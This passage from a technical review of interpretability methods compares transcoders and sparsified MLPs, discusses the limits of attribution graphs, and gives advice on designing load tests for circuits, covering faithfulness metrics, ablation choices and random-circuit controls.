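The simplest substitute Shabalin and Piotrowski tested was a sparsified MLP, which keeps only the 32, 64 or 128 most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this did badly at first, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. After they trained a linear map to correct each sparsified MLP's output, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher. Further trained corrections improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. The same pattern appeared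 in other models.

One substitute can have a worse FVU but a better KL divergence than another because later layers use some parts of an MLP's output more than others. Suppose 90% of the variance lies along a direction that later layers don't use, and 10% lies along a direction that determines the answer. A substitute that reproduces only the first direction has an FVU of 0.1 but gets the answers wrong, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 but gets them right.

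The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders because the linear maps were trained directly for low KL divergence, and the transcoders got no matching correction. The result is therefore better evidence that FVU is a poor guide to behaviour than that neurons make better substitutes. The replacement score can also rank neurons and transcoders differently from KL divergence. With 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from Google's Gemma transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from neurons.

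Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how an MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two responses had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The transcoder entries that closely matched a single neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining entries reached about 0.05. A graph built from the remaining entries may reproduce the layer's output without showing how the layer computes it.

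The linear maps and the study's own transcoders were trained on 128-token passages. The released transcoders in the comparison were trained separately. It is an open question whether neurons keep their lower KL divergence on 1,000-token prompts.

### What fixed attention leaves out

Even a graph with no error terms can miss the mechanism a load test targets. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". The reason is probably that "Sally" followed an earlier "Aunt". They found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

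Retrieval from a list has the same problem. To find who loves pie among 20 people, a model mainly has to direct attention to the right group. Adding groups could change how the model does this without adding any error terms to the graph. If the model picked the wrong person, the graph could trace the wrong name back to the prompt and still get a high completeness score.

### Limits on prompt length

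Attribution graphs become too large to compute in full as prompts get longer. With 88 active entries per token, a prompt of 20 tokens has 1,760 entries and about 1.5 million pairs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 88,000 entries and nearly 4 billion pairs. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier token, so not every pair can have an arrow, but the number of possible arrows still grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length.

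Researchers have therefore mostly used short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short passages and did not break down the scores by length. Shabalin and Piotrowski used prompts of 8 to 20 tokens to measure how often neuron-like entries appear in graphs.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs from Gemma-2-2B to predict whether each line of code the model wrote was correct. The study skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 transcoder entries per graph. If 50 entries were active per token in each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, a graph would reach this limit after about six tokens.

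A fixed limit on graph size can create an apparent effect of load. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph outwards from the output, adding the most influential nodes first and stopping at a target number. The scores count every unexplored node as an error, so if the target stays the same while the prompt grows, the scores will tend to fall even if the transcoders are just as accurate. Pruning can also lower the scores. On one short prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

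### Does the error share grow with length?

No published study seems to plot the share of influence from error terms against the number of tokens or active features. He et al. varied the length of the code, and their classifier's score (AUROC) for distinguishing wrong lines from right ones rose from about 80% in 10-line programs to nearly 92% in 30-line programs. But this score measures bug detection, and the classifier used many properties of the graph besides its error terms.

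He et al. interpret a high ratio of error influence to entry influence as a sign that the model is relying on opaque heuristics, but the transcoders may just perform poorly on unfamiliar text. When Ameisen et al. gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error terms. Unusual filler in a load test could also produce many error terms.

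There are good reasons to expect the error share to grow on heavier prompts. Transcoders with a limited number of active entries may omit some of the extra features, and a longer chain of computation gives errors more chances to enter. However, the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on MLP outputs had their highest error around the tenth token, and transcoders predict those same outputs. Each added token brings more error terms but also more active entries, so the share could stay constant. Growth with length is plausible, but there are very few direct measurements of it.

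## How to design a load test whose result can be read

Lengthening a list from 3 groups to 20 increases the load, but it also makes the prompt longer, may change which part of the list the question refers to, and may cause the ablation to replace more information. Any of these other changes can lower a score even if the model still uses the same mechanism to answer "Who loves pie?", so the tester needs a separate control for each one.

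### Predictions before measurements

Before the sweep, the tester should write down what the mechanism and competing mechanisms predict at each load. For a list, if the positional mechanism gets noisier, the answers should spread over neighbouring groups. If the lexical mechanism takes over, the answers should come from the group that contains the question's word. Without written predictions, the tester can attribute any wrong answer to noise and conclude that the mechanism still operates.

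A prediction's score also needs a lower and an upper reference point. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used equal probabilities as the lower one. For the upper one, they replaced the bell curve in their formula with the model's measured response to position. This raised the score only from 0.95 to about 0.97, so a better description of position could hardly have improved the fit. The tester should recalculate both reference points at each list length, because equal probabilities score differently on 3 groups than on 20.

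### One kind of load at a time

A tester who tries only 3 and 20 groups can't tell a steady decline from a sudden drop at 12, and might report a switch that never happened. Adding levels in between, such as 5, 8 and 12, would show the difference. Padding the shorter lists to the length of the longest, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, keeps the tester from mistaking an effect of token count for an effect of the number of groups.

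A load test also needs to control for the position of the group that the question asks about. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about the first and last groups and 75% of the time about the others, whatever the length of the list. If the tester picks the group at random, average accuracy is 88% with 3 groups and 77% with 20, because a larger share of the questions is about the middle groups. Load would appear to reduce accuracy even though it has no effect at any single position. Reporting accuracy separately for the first, middle and last groups avoids this.

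The model also has to be able to do the task at every level of load. Otherwise the tester may conclude that a mechanism fails to explain behaviour that the model doesn't show. When Rai and colleagues asked GPT-2 small which object was in a box, its accuracy was 50.4% with two boxes, 37.4% with three and 22.6% with five. Guessing among the listed objects would give 50%, 33% and 20%, so the model could hardly do the task at any of these sizes, and the falling accuracy isn't evidence of a decline under load.

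It is better to report separate results for all prompts and for those the model gets right. Dropping every prompt the model gets wrong would remove answers that help to identify noise.

### When faithfulness falls but the error doesn't

Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 and the circuit being tested always scores 0.4 less than the full model, perhaps because it omits a component that always adds 0.4.

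| Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Absolute error | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The faithfulness score falls under load because its denominator shrinks, while the circuit's error stays the same. A tester who plots only faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the circuit breaks down.

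The absolute error can also mislead. If only two names are possible, a logit difference of 4 gives the right one a probability of 98%, and a difference of 3.6 gives it 97%. At the heaviest load, the model's difference of 0.5 gives 62% and the circuit's difference of 0.1 gives 52%. The error is 0.4 in both cases, but at the heaviest load the circuit reproduces very little of the model's remaining preference. The tester should report both measures, along with the scores of the full model, the circuit and the empty circuit at each level.

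A small denominator also magnifies sampling error. If the circuit's average score is uncertain by 0.1, its faithfulness is uncertain by 0.025 in the first row and by 0.2 in the last.

The denominator can be almost zero on individual prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports prompts on which the circuit for indirect object identification scored tens of thousands of percent. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's is 0.4 lower on both. The average of the two ratios is about −19, while the ratio of the averages is 0.80. Averaging before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, is much more stable, but the tester should also report how much the results vary between prompts.

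### The score depends on the ablation method

The same 2024 paper is the main source on how much a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. It repeats, with small changes, Wang and colleagues' test of their GPT-2 circuit. The original score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages, except at the word positions where the circuit uses those heads.

Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% when the test also distinguished word positions. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations scored below 0%. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score, so a load test should use the same number of prompts for the averages at every level.

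The ablations by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which covered all positions and used a second prompt, allow a similar comparison. Ablating the heads outside the circuit caused a loss of 1.44, and ablating every head caused a loss of 3.68. This gives a faithfulness of 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 0.61 for the same 26 heads that originally scored 0.87.

The ablation method can also change which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts that call for a later year. When they used one average for all word positions, the search found a circuit that disagreed with the model on 19% of prompts. With a separate average for each position, it found one that disagreed on 41%, and the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.30. However, both circuits were tiny, with 28 and 33 connections,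 and on indirect objects every circuit in this comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that match the model better may change less with the ablation method.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's input embeddings and used the resulting activations for ablation. Changing the noise strength changed which connections the search selected, so the effect of a stronger ablation can be mistaken for a new mechanism.

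### What ablation removes from a dense input

Replacing a component's activation with its average, or with its activation on a second prompt, removes only information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every light prompt has two names, this ablation preserves the number of names, but if the heavy prompts have anywhere from 10 to 20, it removes that number. A component that carries the number would then seem to become important under load. The tester can prevent this by keeping the number of items constant within each load level.

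Average activations also change as features become active more often. Suppose a component carries 100 features along perpendicular directions, each with a value of 1 when active. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the average activation has every feature at 0.05, which later layers can easily filter out. If each is active on half of the inputs, the component's average activation transmits every feature at half strength, which the component would never do on a real input. The squared length of this average is 50% of a typical activation's, compared with 5% in the sparse case.

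If the replacement activations come from a second prompt, the two prompts' lists may share items. When the tester draws foods from a vocabulary of 40, a food in one two-item list has a 5% chance of appearing in the other. With 20-item lists, the chance is 50%, so the replacement leaves much of the original information in place. The tester can avoid this by drawing the second list from words not used in the first, as long as the vocabulary is large enough.

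The size of the change to the prompt can also grow with the load. Rai and colleagues avoided this in their box prompts by keeping the list and changing only the box named in the question. In their prompts about people, they replaced one name in the two-person version and two names in the three-person version, so adding a third person also made the replacement larger. A tester should run the sweep with at least two ablation methods and be cautious about any effect that appears with only one.

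### Random circuits, exact patching and a second search

A high score at heavy load doesn't support a mechanism if most circuits of the same size would score as well. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this with randomly sampled circuits. Their circuit for indirect objects contained 0.4% of the model's nodes, where a node is one attention head at one word position. It was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained up to about 60% of the nodes.

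Hsu and colleagues drew only ten random circuits, which is too few for a sweep. A circuit that is no better than a typical random one would beat at least eight of the ten by luck about 5% of the time. If a sweep has five levels and uses new random circuits at each, this would happen at least once in about a quarter of sweeps. With a hundred random circuits, a circuit like this would be very unlikely to beat at least 80% of them by luck.

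The empty circuit's score of 0 can't replace this comparison, because an irrelevant circuit doesn't necessarily score 0. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the 118 heads outside the circuit have a faithfulness of −0.29 when tested as a circuit of their own. It also helps to use the same random circuits at every level. If they lose as much as the tested circuit does, the ablation has probably become more damaging in general.

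At each level, the tester should also repeat the earlier checks on the tools by running exact patching on a random sample of components, in both directions, and measuring the reconstruction error of any SAE or transcoder. Otherwise, a failed tool could look like a component losing its role. The tester should also repeat, in the original model, the main interventions made on SAE or transcoder entries.

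Exact scores and gradient estimates both need to be averaged over enough prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates from EAP, it was often larger than the mean. With 100 prompts, the average would then have a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact scores and more than 10% for EAP. A connection near the cutoff could therefore be included in or left out of a circuit by chance.

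The last control is a second circuit of the same size, found at high load with the same method. If it does as badly as the original circuit on the same held-out prompts, the tester has no grounds for saying that the model switched mechanisms.

The tester should compare the light-load and heavy-load circuits by faithfulness, because their overlap is weak evidence of how load affects the mechanism. When Méloux and colleagues repeated their searches on 100 random resamples of the same prompts, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if this figure is above 0.8. If the light-load and heavy-load circuits have an overlap of 0.56, they may differ no more than circuits from two searches at the same load.

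### From results to explanations

The table assumes that the model does better than guessing at every level and that the result holds for more than one ablation method.

| Result under heavier load | Explanation it supports | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers gather around the right item, and overwriting the proposed variable still moves the answer, but less precisely | Same mechanism with more noise | No |
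| Overwriting the old variable no longer changes the answer, but overwriting a rival variable does | Different mechanism | No |
| Both variables affect the answer, in proportions that shift with load | New mixture of mechanisms | Partly: noise in the old mechanism may have caused the shift |
| Gradient scores collapse, but exact patching gives the same scores as at light load | Failure of the gradient estimate | No |
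| An SAE circuit loses faithfulness and reconstruction error rises, but a circuit of heads and neurons still works | Failure of the SAE | Mostly no: the circuit of heads and neurons may be too coarse to show a change |
| Faithfulness falls, but the absolute error stays the same | None, since the denominator has shrunk | Yes: the model's weaker preference still needs an explanation |
| Accuracy declines smoothly, with no other evidence | Noise or a gradual change of mixture | Yes |
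| The old circuit fails on heavy prompts, and a new one works on both light and heavy prompts | An added step, or an old circuit that was incomplete from the start | Yes: add the missing connections and retest on new light prompts |
| The old and new circuits both do no better than random ones | Failure of the search or ablation, or a mechanism spread over too many components | Yes: try exact patching and larger circuits |
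| Accuracy holds, but no proposed variable controls the answer | Unknown mechanism or failure of patching | Yes |
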